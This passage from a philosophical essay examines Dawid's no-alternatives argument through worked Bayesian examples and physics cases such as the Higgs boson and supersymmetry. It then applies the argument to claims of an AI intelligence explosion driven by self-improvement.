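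0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.17 = 0.39

The problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If there are five alternatives, the search fails with probability 0.1 on an easy problem and 0.8 on a hard one, an average of 0.45. If there are none, it always fails. The overall probability of failure is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.615.

Now suppose the search fails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that there are no alternatives rises from 0.3 to 0.3 / 0.615, or 0.49. The credence in the theory becomes

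0.49 × 0.9 + 0.51 × 0.17 = 0.53

So the failed search has raised credence in the theory from 0.39 to 0.53, without any new measurement of what the theory describes. A successful search would have lowered it to 0.17, because in this example a theory with one known alternative must have five in all.

### When the problem is too hard

The failed search also raises the credence that the problem is hard from 0.50 to 0.70. A search fails with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 if the problem is hard and 0.37 if it is easy, so the probability that the problem is hard after a failure is 0.5 × 0.86 / 0.615 ≈ 0.70.

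Two explanations for the failed search are now almost equally probable. Either there are no alternatives (0.49), or there are five and the problem is too hard for the people searching (0.46). The probability that scientists missed five alternatives when the problem was easy is only 0.06. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, a 2023 paper, calls unconceived alternatives the "obvious vulnerability" of the argument, and the second explanation describes how scientists would miss them.

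Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that the argument needs more than the theorem to succeed, because the failed search must support the theory more than it supports the claim that the problem is too complicated for current science. They add that this is hard to prove in general, because the result depends on the probabilities and on the measure of support used.

The result changes a great deal if scientists start with a credence of 0.9 that the problem is hard. The search would then miss five alternatives with probability 0.73, so its failure is not very surprising whether or not alternatives exist. Credence in the theory rises only from 0.39 to 0.44, while credence that the problem is hard rises from 0.90 to 0.95. The second increase is slightly larger in absolute terms, but the first is larger in proportion, at 13 per cent against 6 per cent.

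A long search can help. Suppose that ten groups look for an alternative, and that on a hard problem each has an independent 0.8 chance of missing all five. The chance that every group misses them is then only about 0.11, so the credence in the theory rises to 0.82 and the credence that the problem is hard returns to its original 0.5. But groups with the same training and assumptions may all fail for the same reason, and in the extreme case ten failures provide no more evidence than one.

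The second assumption, that difficulty is unrelated to the number of alternatives, matters less. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general theorem without it. The rival explanation remains, however, because people can still fail to find existing alternatives when the problem is hard.

### The Higgs boson

In the early 1960s, physicists hoped to describe the forces between particles with gauge theories, whose equations have a particular kind of symmetry. That symmetry seemed to require force-carrying particles to have no mass. But the weak nuclear force, which causes some radioactive decay, acts only over tiny distances, and this suggested that its carriers are heavy.

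In 1964, Peter Higgs and two groups of physicists got around the difficulty by proposing a field that fills all of space and interacts with particles to give them mass. The equations keep their symmetry, but the field's lowest-energy state does not share it. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking. The Higgs boson is the particle that belongs to this field.

The mechanism became part of the Standard Model, the theory of all the known elementary particles and every force except gravity. In 1983, experimenters at CERN found the heavy carriers of the weak force, with masses close to those physicists had calculated from the theory. The Higgs boson remained undetected for almost three more decades.

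According to Dawid and colleagues, the no-alternatives argument that physicists relied on from the 1980s was about a general type of theory. Physicists believed that only a gauge theory in which one or more scalar fields break the symmetry could account for the available data. A scalar field, like temperature, has a size at each point in space but no direction.

Physicists were much less sure how this happened in nature. There might be one scalar field or several, and the fields might be elementary or made of smaller constituents. So they strongly expected the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's most powerful accelerator, to find whatever played the role of the Higgs field, but they did not particularly trust any specific model of it.

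The theorem explains the difference. Physicists had searched for an alternative to the general mechanism and failed to find one, so the premise held. The premise was false from the start for a specific model, such as the one with a single elementary Higgs boson, because physicists knew of several other models that would also fit the data. The discovery in 2012 was therefore a success for the general claim, but the argument had never singled out the model that the new particle turned out to resemble.

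Woit does not accept the Higgs case as a success for this kind of reasoning. He objects in *String Theory and Post-Empiricism* that there were plenty of alternatives before 2012, including technicolor and supersymmetry, although all were more complicated and none had any supporting evidence. In technicolor theories, a new force binds new particles into composites that act as the Higgs field. Supersymmetric theories pair each known particle with a heavier partner and contain their own Higgs fields. By Dawid and colleagues' broad way of counting theories, most of these alternatives are versions of the Higgs mechanism rather than rivals to it.

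The more versions a theory includes, the easier it is to say that it has no alternatives, but the less it predicts. Physicists who were confident in the mechanism could conclude that the collider would probably find something, but not what the particle's mass would be or whether there would be one particle or five.

Woit's other objection is more serious. The Standard Model had passed many precise tests, which provided a great deal of indirect evidence for the Higgs boson. He considers a no-alternatives argument for such a theory "something completely different" from one for a theory with no experimental evidence at all. Dawid would partly agree, since he also requires other theories in the field to have passed real tests. But the indirect evidence makes it difficult to tell how much the failed search for alternatives added to the case for the Higgs boson, because physicists who ignored the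 search might still have expected to find the particle. This one success is therefore weak evidence that a no-alternatives argument would work for a theory without such indirect evidence.

### Does the theorem assume what it sets out to prove?

Dawid and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to empiricists, who think that only evidence about what a theory describes can confirm it. In *Dawid et al.'s (2015) No Alternatives Argument*, the philosopher van Basshuysen (2015) replies that the theorem cannot persuade anyone who isn't already persuaded. He objects to its fourth and fifth assumptions, which make a theory's probability depend on how many alternatives it has. The theory doesn't describe how many alternatives it has, so an empiricist has no reason to grant that the number matters.

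The reason Dawid and colleagues give is that scientists have no perfectly reliable way to choose the right theory. Van Basshuysen answers that when only one theory is known, scientists do not choose between theories at all. The fact that they came up with this theory could count in its favour if people trust their judgement, but that would be an argument from authority, and so another case of the non-empirical evidence in dispute.

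The other option van Basshuysen considers is the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when nothing favours any of them. The worked example uses this principle to get its figure of 0.17, or about one sixth, because the theory is one of six. He finds this unreasonable, because scientists have reasons to believe their own theory and know nothing about the unknown ones.

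He also offers a counterexample, in which a theory becomes less probable after an alternative is ruled out. Ten theories each have a probability of 0.1. The first five imply some background hypothesis, and the other five imply that it is false, so the hypothesis has a probability of 0.5. Then scientists rule out the first theory, and the probability of the hypothesis falls to 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44. Van Basshuysen argues that this fall is further evidence against the four remaining theories that imply the hypothesis. Once he takes it into account, each of them has a probability of about 0.099, slightly below the original 0.1.

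This counterexample does not work, because it counts the same evidence twice. Ruling out the first theory raises each of the other nine to 0.11 by Bayes' rule. The four that imply the background hypothesis then add up to 0.44, which is exactly its new probability. The fall in the background hypothesis has no other cause, so there is nothing left to adjust for. (After his adjustment, the nine probabilities also add up to slightly more than 1.)

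The complaint about the missing justification doesn't depend on the counterexample. Dawid in effect offers an answer in his 2017 paper. Anyone who trusts a tested theory assumes that it has few alternatives, as the physicists who accepted the accelerating universe did. If there were no limit to the number of theories that fit the data, every possible continuation of the pattern so far would be predicted by some plausible theory, and nobody could expect the one that scientists happened to develop to be right. An empiricist who denies that the number of alternatives matters would therefore also have to explain why anyone should trust tested theories.

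McCoy (2021), in *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning*, makes a related case about arguments by elimination. In one well-known reconstruction, Einstein arrived at the equations of general relativity by starting with a range of possible equations and imposing several requirements, such as conserving energy and momentum and agreeing with Newton's theory where gravity is weak. Only one candidate survived. This reasoning is sound if the range included the right equation, but the data used to eliminate candidates cannot show that the range was wide enough. McCoy argues that showing this requires a broader kind of evidence, such as Dawid's meta-empirical evidence.

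These replies make it hard to deny that the number of alternatives matters, but they do not settle how much. The more we trust scientists to pick the right theory from several, the less the number matters, and the less we learn from their failure to find other theories. Suppose that in the worked example their theory is viable with probability 0.6 even when it has five alternatives. The credence then starts at 0.69, and the failed search raises it only to 0.75.

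### How small the confirmation can be

The theorem guarantees a rise in credence but sets no lower limit on its size. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger concede this on Oxford University Press's blog, where they write that the support may be "only a tiny little bit". They think the strength of the support depends on the context and may differ between string theory, palaeontology and detective stories.

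Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, applies his demand for more than negligible confirmation to the theorem. Since the theorem cannot guarantee this, he concludes that Dawid's wider project would have to succeed without this version of the argument. He also argues that the rise in probability is significant only if one chooses implausible initial probabilities for the number of alternatives, which he calls gerrymandered.

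The table varies the worked example's initial probability that there are no alternatives and keeps the other numbers fixed, except in the last column, which is for a problem that scientists know to be easy.

| Initial probability of no alternatives | Credence before the search | After it fails (easy or hard equally likely) | After it fails (known to be easy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
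| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

If someone starts out almost certain that there are alternatives, the failed search barely raises their credence, and not much more even if the problem is easy. The theorem holds in that row, as in the others. Dawid's standard of significant confirmation requires moving from a low credence to a substantial one, and for that a person needs both an open mind about the number of alternatives and a search that would probably have found any that existed.

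Dawid's reply, *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021), argues that in a successful research field, one can plausibly assume the initial probabilities needed for significant confirmation. If physicists in a field have often predicted new results correctly, there were probably few alternatives to their earlier theories, and this gives some reason to start nearer the bottom of the table than the top.

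This answers the charge of gerrymandering for fields that have such a record. But it also implies that the failed search is not enough, since most of the difference between the first row and the last comes from what people believed before anyone searched. Menon's objection still applies in a young field with few tested predictions.

### Whether the argument discourages rivals

In *No alternative to proliferation*, the physicist Oriti (2017) objects to the premise itself. He works on quantum gravity, where several research programmes compete, and he thinks that a whole community, given enough time, never comes up with only one idea. Scientists often end up with a single accepted theory, but in his view this happens because tests eliminated the others.

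Oriti sees two ways a theory could appear to have no alternatives before it is tested. Scientists may define the problem so narrowly that only one theory qualifies. For example, if a theory of quantum gravity must also unify all the forces, many approaches drop out. Or they may dismiss the rivals as underdeveloped. But a rival may be underdeveloped because few people have worked on it, which is little evidence of whether it is viable. In both cases, Oriti argues, the claim that there are no alternatives merely restates earlier judgements, and people ought to examine those judgements.

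De Baerdemaeker and Dawid give an example of the narrow definitions that worry Oriti. They examine a no-alternatives argument for modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND), a 1983 proposal to explain the motion of galaxies by changing the laws of motion or gravity. Most cosmologists prefer to explain that motion by dark matter, which nobody can see. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid reject the argument because it depends on conditions about falsifiability or explanation that have no bearing on whether a theory is likely to be right. So Dawid does not accept every claim that a theory has no alternatives. He and Oriti agree that the conditions need scrutiny, but Oriti doubts that any set of conditions would pass.

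Oriti also cites the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who argues that scientists in almost every field have repeatedly managed to think of only one or a few theories that fit their evidence, and that later scientists found very different theories that fit it just as well. Stanford's history is a reason to think that scientific problems are usually hard in the theorem's sense. The worked example would then resemble the version in which "hard" starts with a probability of 0.9 and the theory's probability reaches only 0.44.

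Oriti also objects that the argument could discourage research on alternatives. If a failed search increases confidence in the leading theory, fewer people may work on rivals, so the next search is also more likely to fail. The consensus could then grow stronger without anyone learning anything new about nature. Under what Oriti calls the principle of proliferation, scientists should instead build as many alternatives as they can, however well supported the current theory is, and develop them far enough for a fair comparison. He considers this especially important where tests are scarce, because competition between theories is then the main protection against shared biases.

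Dawid reaches a different conclusion in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* (2020; journal version 2022). He argues that the method can be made coherent and that it distinguishes between theories well enough to be a useful sign of viability. He also argues that taking it seriously is a reason to pursue rival programmes rather than suppress them.

The theorem supports him on the last point. A failed search is informative only if it had a good chance of succeeding. If hardly anyone looks for alternatives, so that five of them would escape notice with probability 0.95, failing to find one raises the credence in the worked example only from 0.39 to 0.40. A physicist who wants to use the no-alternatives argument therefore needs other people to search for alternatives with enough time and money to succeed.

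That answer concerns what the evidence justifies, but Oriti also worries about how people behave. A careful reasoner would give a failed search less weight when fewer people have searched. Funders may notice only that no rival has appeared, and they are often the same people whose confidence in the leading theory reduced the search.

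## Whether the self-improvement argument lacks alternatives

Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have spent years looking for flaws in the argument for an intelligence explosion, so they have not neglected alternatives in the way that worries Oriti. Whether they have found any depends on what counts as an alternative.

### What counts as an alternative

Dawid and colleagues count the simple Higgs model as one theory, whatever the mass of the particle, because changing the value of a parameter does not make a new theory. A real alternative needs a new mechanism, or at least a new explanation of why something happens.

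By this rule, the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r is a single theory, and r = 0.8 and r = 1.2 are two versions of it. If nobody could find a rival to the equation, that would be a reason to think AI progress follows it with some value of r, but not a reason to think r is above 1, which is what much of the dispute is about.

Suppose someone gives the equation a credence of 0.6, and thinks that if it is right, r has a 0.3 chance of being above 1. If acceleration is impossible when the equation is wrong, their credence in the acceleration claim is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If a failed search for rivals raises their credence in the equation to 0.9, their credence in the acceleration claim rises to 0.27. However many such searches fail, it can't rise above 0.3 without evidence about r itself.

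Treating "r is above 1" and "r is below 1" as separate theories doesn't show that the explosion claim lacks alternatives, because the second is then an alternative that has been known for a long time. A defender of the claim can reasonably separate them on the grounds that r is not like the Higgs mass. A heavier Higgs boson would still have done the same job, whereas moving r from 0.8 to 1.2 turns slowing growth into an explosion. Dawid and colleagues also leave it to the scientists in a field to decide which theories are distinct, and people who study AI progress do treat these two outcomes as opposing views.

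Defenders of the self-improvement argument do better to point to a mechanism in which each gain in efficiency supplies more AI researchers, who find the next gain sooner. A rival argument would then need a different mechanism that fits the same data but prevents the acceleration.

Viability in Dawid's sense always refers to a stated range of conditions, which for AI is a range of ability. How much data a rival has to fit therefore depends on the claim it competes with. The feedback claim is about existing systems, but the explosion claim extends to systems far beyond human level, for which nobody has data. A rival to the explosion claim only has to agree with it about systems built so far, so such rivals are easy to invent and hard to rule out.

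### Diminishing returns

Thorstad has developed the case against an intelligence explosion in most detail. In the later version of his paper, in *Philosophical Studies*, he calls the growth assumptions "undersupported" instead of "implausible", but he still writes that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and gives five reasons to doubt the growth that is supposed to follow. They concern the burden of proof, the growing difficulty of finding ideas, the weak link between computing power and intelligence, bottlenecks, and physical limits.

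Thorstad argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares such models with a 1960 forecast that fitted the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

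This is a reason to start with a low credence, but it isn't an alternative theory. The population example also partly supports the explosion claim. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over about the last million years, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. That acceleration eventually ended, but the explosion claim requires only that acceleration continue for a long run, as it did here.

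Thorstad's point about ideas does describe a mechanism. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because good ideas become harder to find no matter who is looking for them.

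He also cites Moore's law, which holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept up that pace only by doing far more research.

The best answer is that Thorstad describes what a fixed amount of research achieves, but in self-improvement the amount of research grows. His figures cover forty-three years of Moore's law, or about 21.5 doublings. If research effort rose eighteen-fold over that period to make up for lost productivity, each doubling took only about 14 per cent more research than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the available research labour, the supply would have grown much faster than the need. In Jones's equation, these figures make β about 0.19 times λ, and acceleration requires only that β is smaller than λ.

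That ratio is for chips, while the acceleration claim is about software, where the ratio may be different. Chipmakers also needed expensive factories, which extra AI researchers could not replace. But the example shows that a steep fall in research productivity is compatible with acceleration.

It also weakens Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom. Bostrom reads Moore's law as steady exponential progress from a constant research effort. If effort then rises in proportion to the machines' intelligence, r is 2. Thorstad rightly objects that the effort was never constant. But correcting this mistake lowers r only to about 1.8 when λ is 1. Thorstad has to rely on his point about computing power and intelligence to get r below 1.

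Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The largest chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. In each, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

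Some of those results depend on the scale, since linear progress in Elo ratings is exponential progress in the odds of winning. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that the scale does not affect the strength of the feedback loop. In the earlier example, the core loop had a strength of 2 × 0.35 = 0.7. Replacing the capability measure with its square root changes the two elasticities to 1 and 0.7, and their product is still 0.7.

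The important quantity is therefore how much extra research each gain in efficiency provides, which chess ratings and weather forecasts don't measure. In the chip example, progress would accelerate if each doubling of transistors added more than 14 per cent to research labour. Diminishing returns could well keep r below 1, but only by changing the balance between λ and β within the same equation. By Dawid and colleagues' rule, an account based on diminishing returns is therefore a low-r version of the feedback model, not an alternative to it.

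### Bottlenecks

Bottlenecks are a different mechanism because they weaken the feedback as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts that would stall for this reason. Thorstad makes the same point about algorithms. If programmers cannot speed up one-tenth of an algorithm's work, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster.

AI research could have the same structure. Suppose a project's time is split equally between thinking and running experiments. If AI makes the thinking a hundred times faster and the experiments take as long as before, the project goes only about twice as fast. Making the thinking 1 per cent faster speeds up the project by about 0.5 per cent at the start, but by only about 0.01 per cent after the hundredfold gain. Feedback that is strong when measured today could therefore fade later, which a model with a constant r leaves out.

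Cunningham and colleagues list several inputs that could become scarce. One is computing power for experiments, since AI companies train many trial models before they settle on a design. The best answer is that researchers could adapt: they might choose experiments more carefully, and better algorithms let them train a trial model of a given ability with less computing power. If careful thinking could replace experiments easily enough for the elasticity to stay at 0.5, the hundredfold gain would make research ten times faster instead of twice as fast. This depends partly on whether small experiments are enough. The savings disappear if trial models have to grow along with the largest models, and Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether they have to.

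Computing power for training could also run short. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argue that algorithmic progress has depended on ever larger training runs. If they are right, progress could slow once computing power stops growing. More capable AI could ease the shortage by earning the money for more chips. That would support the explosion claim but not the acceleration claim, which says that AI progress can keep speeding up without more chips. The pace would also then depend on how long it takes to build factories and data centres.

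Data may be another bottleneck. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", meaning that much of what looks like better algorithms is better training material. Some of these gains, such as those from filtering out poor text, can probably be made only once. But AI systems could help design new practice tasks for their successors, and Anson Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress has let models learn more from existing data.

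Human judgment might be the hardest input to replace. Researchers speak of "taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. If AI systems lack it, the few people who have it will limit the pace of research, however many AI assistants they have. In a comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, an Anthropic model made better research decisions than humans 64 per cent of the time. This suggests that the need for human judgment is becoming less of a constraint, although choosing well at a single step is easier than directing a research programme for a year.

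Thorstad's remaining objection is that growth eventually runs into physical limits. Chips that draw too much power overheat, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These limits apply mainly to hardware. Software could keep improving on existing chips until it came close to the best they allow, and Thorstad does not show how far away that is. He suggests that researchers may already be near the best possible algorithms in some areas. But Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700. Physical limits would eventually end an explosion, but that could happen well above human level.

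### Gains confined to checkable tasks

AI might also improve very quickly at some tasks and slowly at others. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Most evaluations of self-improvement use easily verified tasks. When the three researchers had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

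Current AI systems learn best on tasks where a program can score the result, but no program can reliably score whether a research question was worth asking. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI research agents might therefore make steady progress on benchmarks while remaining worse at making major breakthroughs, such as developing models that learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings.

Thorstad makes a related criticism of Chalmers's example of Turing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they could not design a computer. If one person can be better at designing machines than another who is more generally intelligent, then AI systems could also become much better at designing AI without becoming much better at everything else.

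Ord adds that a narrow success can look like an explosion on a graph. Suppose engineers measure how long a system works, on average, before it makes a mistake. The figure might rise from 100 hours to 1,000 and then to 10,000, and if the system stopped making mistakes, it would be infinite, even though reliability had only risen from slightly below 100 per cent to exactly 100 per cent. Ord thinks that the "time horizon", a widely used measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, behaves somewhat like this. It tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

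The best reply is that much AI research is checkable. For example, researchers can measure whether a new training method reaches a given score with less computing power. AI systems could therefore keep improving AI by working only on problems with clear answers, and they might still find a more efficient way to learn, which Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out. This makes acceleration possible despite the chasm, but an explosion in general ability only conceivable. The rejected papers are evidence about current agents. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with better models, and the results could change.

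### Generation time

Ord bases his own alternative on the time researchers need to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. He calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time. The growth equation leaves it out by treating improvement as continuous.

Suppose AI's ability doubles with each generation, and a generation always takes six months. Ten generations fit into five years, so ability grows 2^10 = 1,024-fold. This is ordinary exponential growth and never reaches an asymptote. There is still no asymptote if each generation multiplies ability by more than the last. If the first generation multiplies ability by 2, the next by 3, and so on up to 11, ability grows about 40 million-fold in five years. Growth accelerates sharply, but ability is still finite, because a finite number of finite steps cannot add up to infinity.

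An asymptote is possible only if the generations get shorter. If the first takes one year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 years

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop in which faster chips speed up the AIs that design the next chips. In his model, each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes one year, infinitely many doublings fit into two years, so ability grows without limit before the two years are over.

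Ord proves that an asymptote requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the gains in ability to add up to an infinite one. Generations can keep getting shorter without meeting the first condition. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length has no limit, so there is no asymptote, however large the gains are. The gains can be tiny, as long as their sum has no limit.

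Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that improve AI take very different amounts of time. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades, while designing a better training process takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around it, such as its instructions and tools, within seconds. But the fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better. A system that kept rewriting its tools without changing the underlying model would probably soon run out of improvements. Ord expects that AI could shorten each loop considerably, but only down to some minimum.

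In his sketch of what might happen next, progress begins at the exponential pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth accelerates. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, provided that each generation still improves ability by the same proportion. Growth eventually levels off as the technology reaches its limits.

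This is a real alternative to the growth equation with r above 1, since it has a different mechanism and predicts that the acceleration will end. But it does little to refute the explosion claim, which doesn't require ability to become infinite in finite time. Suppose each generation doubles ability, and generation times start at one year and halve until they reach a minimum of one month. The first four generations take a little under two years. Ability then doubles every month, growing 4,096-fold in the following year. A minimum generation time would prevent an explosion only if it were long or the gains in each generation were small.

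### Institutions and the pace of AI's effects

Kapoor and colleagues are best known for a view that sounds like another rival to the self-improvement argument. They expect the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI's capabilities, to limit how fast AI transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They see this as a reason to reform how regulators test drugs, not to dismiss AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call those technologies "normal" too, despite their enormous effects.

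Kapoor and colleagues do not dispute the feedback, acceleration or explosion claim, because all three are about what AI systems can do, and they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They dispute the further claim that an explosion in capabilities would transform society equally quickly. The usual reply is that a superintelligent system would overcome the obstacles to such a transformation. Kapoor and colleagues answer that people who say this often ignore what the obstacles are. The wide gap they describe between checkable and open-ended tasks does bear on the explosion claim, since that claim requires gains in abilities generally.

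Institutions could also slow AI research itself. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. These cancellations matter if progress depends on more computing power, but much less for the acceleration claim, which assumes that computing power stays fixed.

### Where the premise holds

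Nobody has found an alternative to the feedback claim. Critics dispute how strong the feedback is and how long it will last, but not that AI speeds up some AI research. The claim does not need a no-alternatives argument, though, because researchers have already observed this speedup.

The premise that there are no alternatives is false for the acceleration claim. An obvious alternative is that r is below 1, if different values of r count as different theories. Even if they don't, there are bottleneck models, in which the feedback fades as AI improves, and Ord's model, in which acceleration stops once generations can't get any shorter. All of these fit the fact that AI already helps with AI research.

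The premise is even further from true for the explosion claim. The alternatives include an acceleration that stops early enough, one confined to checkable tasks, and one that meets a ceiling not far above human level. In Dawid and colleagues' theorem, if failing to find alternatives raises the credence in a theory, then finding one must lower it. People who became confident in an explosion because they could think of no other outcome should therefore be less confident once they learn of these alternatives.

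## Unexpected explanations, supersymmetry and AI self-improvement

A theory with known rivals may still gain support from unexpected explanatory coherence, which means solving problems it wasn't designed to solve. Supersymmetry is a good test of this idea because it seemed to solve three problems that its inventors did not have in mind, and the Large Hadron Collider has since tested part of the theory.

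### Why unplanned successes can be informative

Dawid compares the number of problems in a field with the number of theories that scientists could develop. If there are far more theories than problems, nobody should expect a theory developed for one problem to solve another. If there are far fewer theories, each must solve several problems on average, and a theory with no rivals must solve every one. So when a theory solves a problem it wasn't developed for, that supports the hypothesis that few theories are possible, which indirectly supports the theory.

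Suppose a field has five problems and M possible theories, and the solution to each problem is picked at random from the M theories. Scientists find the theory that solves the first problem. It has a 1/M chance of solving each of the other four, so on average it solves 4/M more problems, which is 2 if M is 2 but only 0.04 if M is 100.

Now suppose a physicist thinks M is either 2, with probability 0.1, or 100, with probability 0.9. The theory turns out to solve at least two of the other four problems. The chance of this is 0.69 if M is 2 and 0.0006 if M is 100, so the physicist's credence that M is 2 rises from 0.1 to 0.99. Their credence that the theory will also solve a sixth problem rises from 0.06 to 0.50.

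This result depends on the picks being random. Dawid warns that the problems may be linked in ways that have nothing to do with the particular theory. Suppose there is a 0.05 chance that two of the problems are so closely linked to the first that any theory that solves it also solves them. The same success then raises the credence that M is 2 only to 0.61. Oriti similarly suggests that the successes may come from a general principle that rival theories share.

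The number of problems the theorists tried also matters. If M is 100 and they try the theory on 200 further problems, they should expect two successes by chance. People who report only the successes can make an ordinary theory look remarkable.

Unexpected coherence can also strengthen Dawid's other arguments. For example, if physicists keep finding unplanned connections in string theory, they must understand the field to some degree, which gives some reason to think they would notice alternatives to the theory.

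### What supersymmetry seemed to explain

Physicists divide particles into fermions, such as electrons and quarks, and bosons, such as the photon and the Higgs boson. Supersymmetry gives every known particle a "superpartner" of the other kind. The partners of quarks are squarks, for instance, and the partner of the gluon, which carries the strong nuclear force, is the gluino.

*A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (Dawid and Wells, 2024) describes how theorists developed supersymmetry in the early 1970s for formal reasons. Some wanted to include fermions in string theory, and others wanted to extend the known symmetries of space and time. No measurement required it. If the symmetry were exact, the electron's superpartner would be as light as the electron, and experimenters would have found it long ago. The symmetry must therefore be broken, which makes the superpartners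 heavier, but the theory does not determine how heavy.

Theorists later realised that superpartners not far above the energies then within reach could explain three things.

One was a pattern in the strengths of the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces, which change with energy. When physicists extrapolate the measured strengths to higher energies without superpartners, the three come closest at about 10^14 GeV but do not quite meet (a proton has a mass of just under 1 GeV). In the early 1990s, precision measurements from LEP, an earlier collider at CERN, showed that with superpartners near 1 TeV (1,000 GeV), the three strengths meet almost exactly, at about 2 × 10^16 GeV. Dawid and Wells estimate that three strengths picked at random would come close enough to suggest a common origin only about 0.5 per cent of the time, or nearly 5 per cent if they were drawn from a narrower range.

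Supersymmetry also offered an explanation for dark matter. If the lightest superpartner is stable, it would have survived from the early universe as invisible matter. Its mass would have to be below a few TeV, or there would be more dark matter than astronomers infer. But supersymmetry does not guarantee that the lightest superpartner is stable. Theorists also have to assume that nature conserves a quantity called R-parity.

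The third was the gap between the energy scale of the weak force, about 100 GeV, and the scale at which gravity becomes strong, about 10^19 GeV. Quantum effects should pull the mass of the Higgs boson up towards the highest energy in the theory. In the Standard Model, keeping it at 125 GeV requires two enormous numbers to cancel to roughly one part in 10^34. Physicists call a theory "natural" if it doesn't need such delicate cancellations. In supersymmetry, each superpartner largely cancels the effect of its known partner, and what remains depends on how heavy the superpartners are.

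These successes did not support supersymmetry equally. Other theories also supply dark matter particles, and theorists proposed technicolor and extra dimensions of space to explain the gap. These two successes may therefore reflect something that many theories with new particles near 1 TeV share, as Oriti's objection suggests. The meeting of the three forces was more specific to supersymmetry, but it explains something only if the forces have a common origin.

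### Grand unification and the 1983 search for proton decay

Grand unified theories treat the three forces as parts of a single force. They were attractive even without supersymmetry, because the known matter particles fit neatly into the groups that the simplest such theories require. Dawid and Wells checked how surprising this fit is by giving the particles other possible charges. They found 62 mathematically consistent sets of charges, only two of which fit.

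Grand unified theories also predict that protons decay, because they contain very heavy particles that can turn quarks into lighter particles such as electrons. By 1981 theorists expected an average proton lifetime of about 10^30 years. That is far longer than the age of the universe, but 3,000 tonnes of water contain about 10^33 protons, so around 1,000 of them should decay every year. In 1983 the Irvine–Michigan–Brookhaven collaboration, which was watching a huge underground tank of water, announced that it had seen no decays. It put the lifetime above 1.9 × 10^31 years. (Dawid and Wells print both lifetimes in seconds, but this must be a slip. At 10^30 seconds, the same water would produce 1,000 decays every second.)

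The result was a severe disappointment, and confidence in grand unification stayed low for the rest of the decade. It recovered when the LEP measurements suggested unification at a higher energy. The proton's lifetime grows with the fourth power of that energy, so raising it from 10^14 to 2 × 10^16 GeV multiplies the predicted lifetime by 1.6 billion, far beyond what the experiment could test. Theorists had independent evidence for the higher energy, so the revision wasn't arbitrary. Dawid and Wells add that theorists should never have been so sure of a decay in 1983, because they had greatly underestimated the uncertainty in their calculations.

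Still, the neat fit of the particles had made physicists confident about a number that it did not determine. Something similar happened with supersymmetry.

### What the Large Hadron Collider excluded

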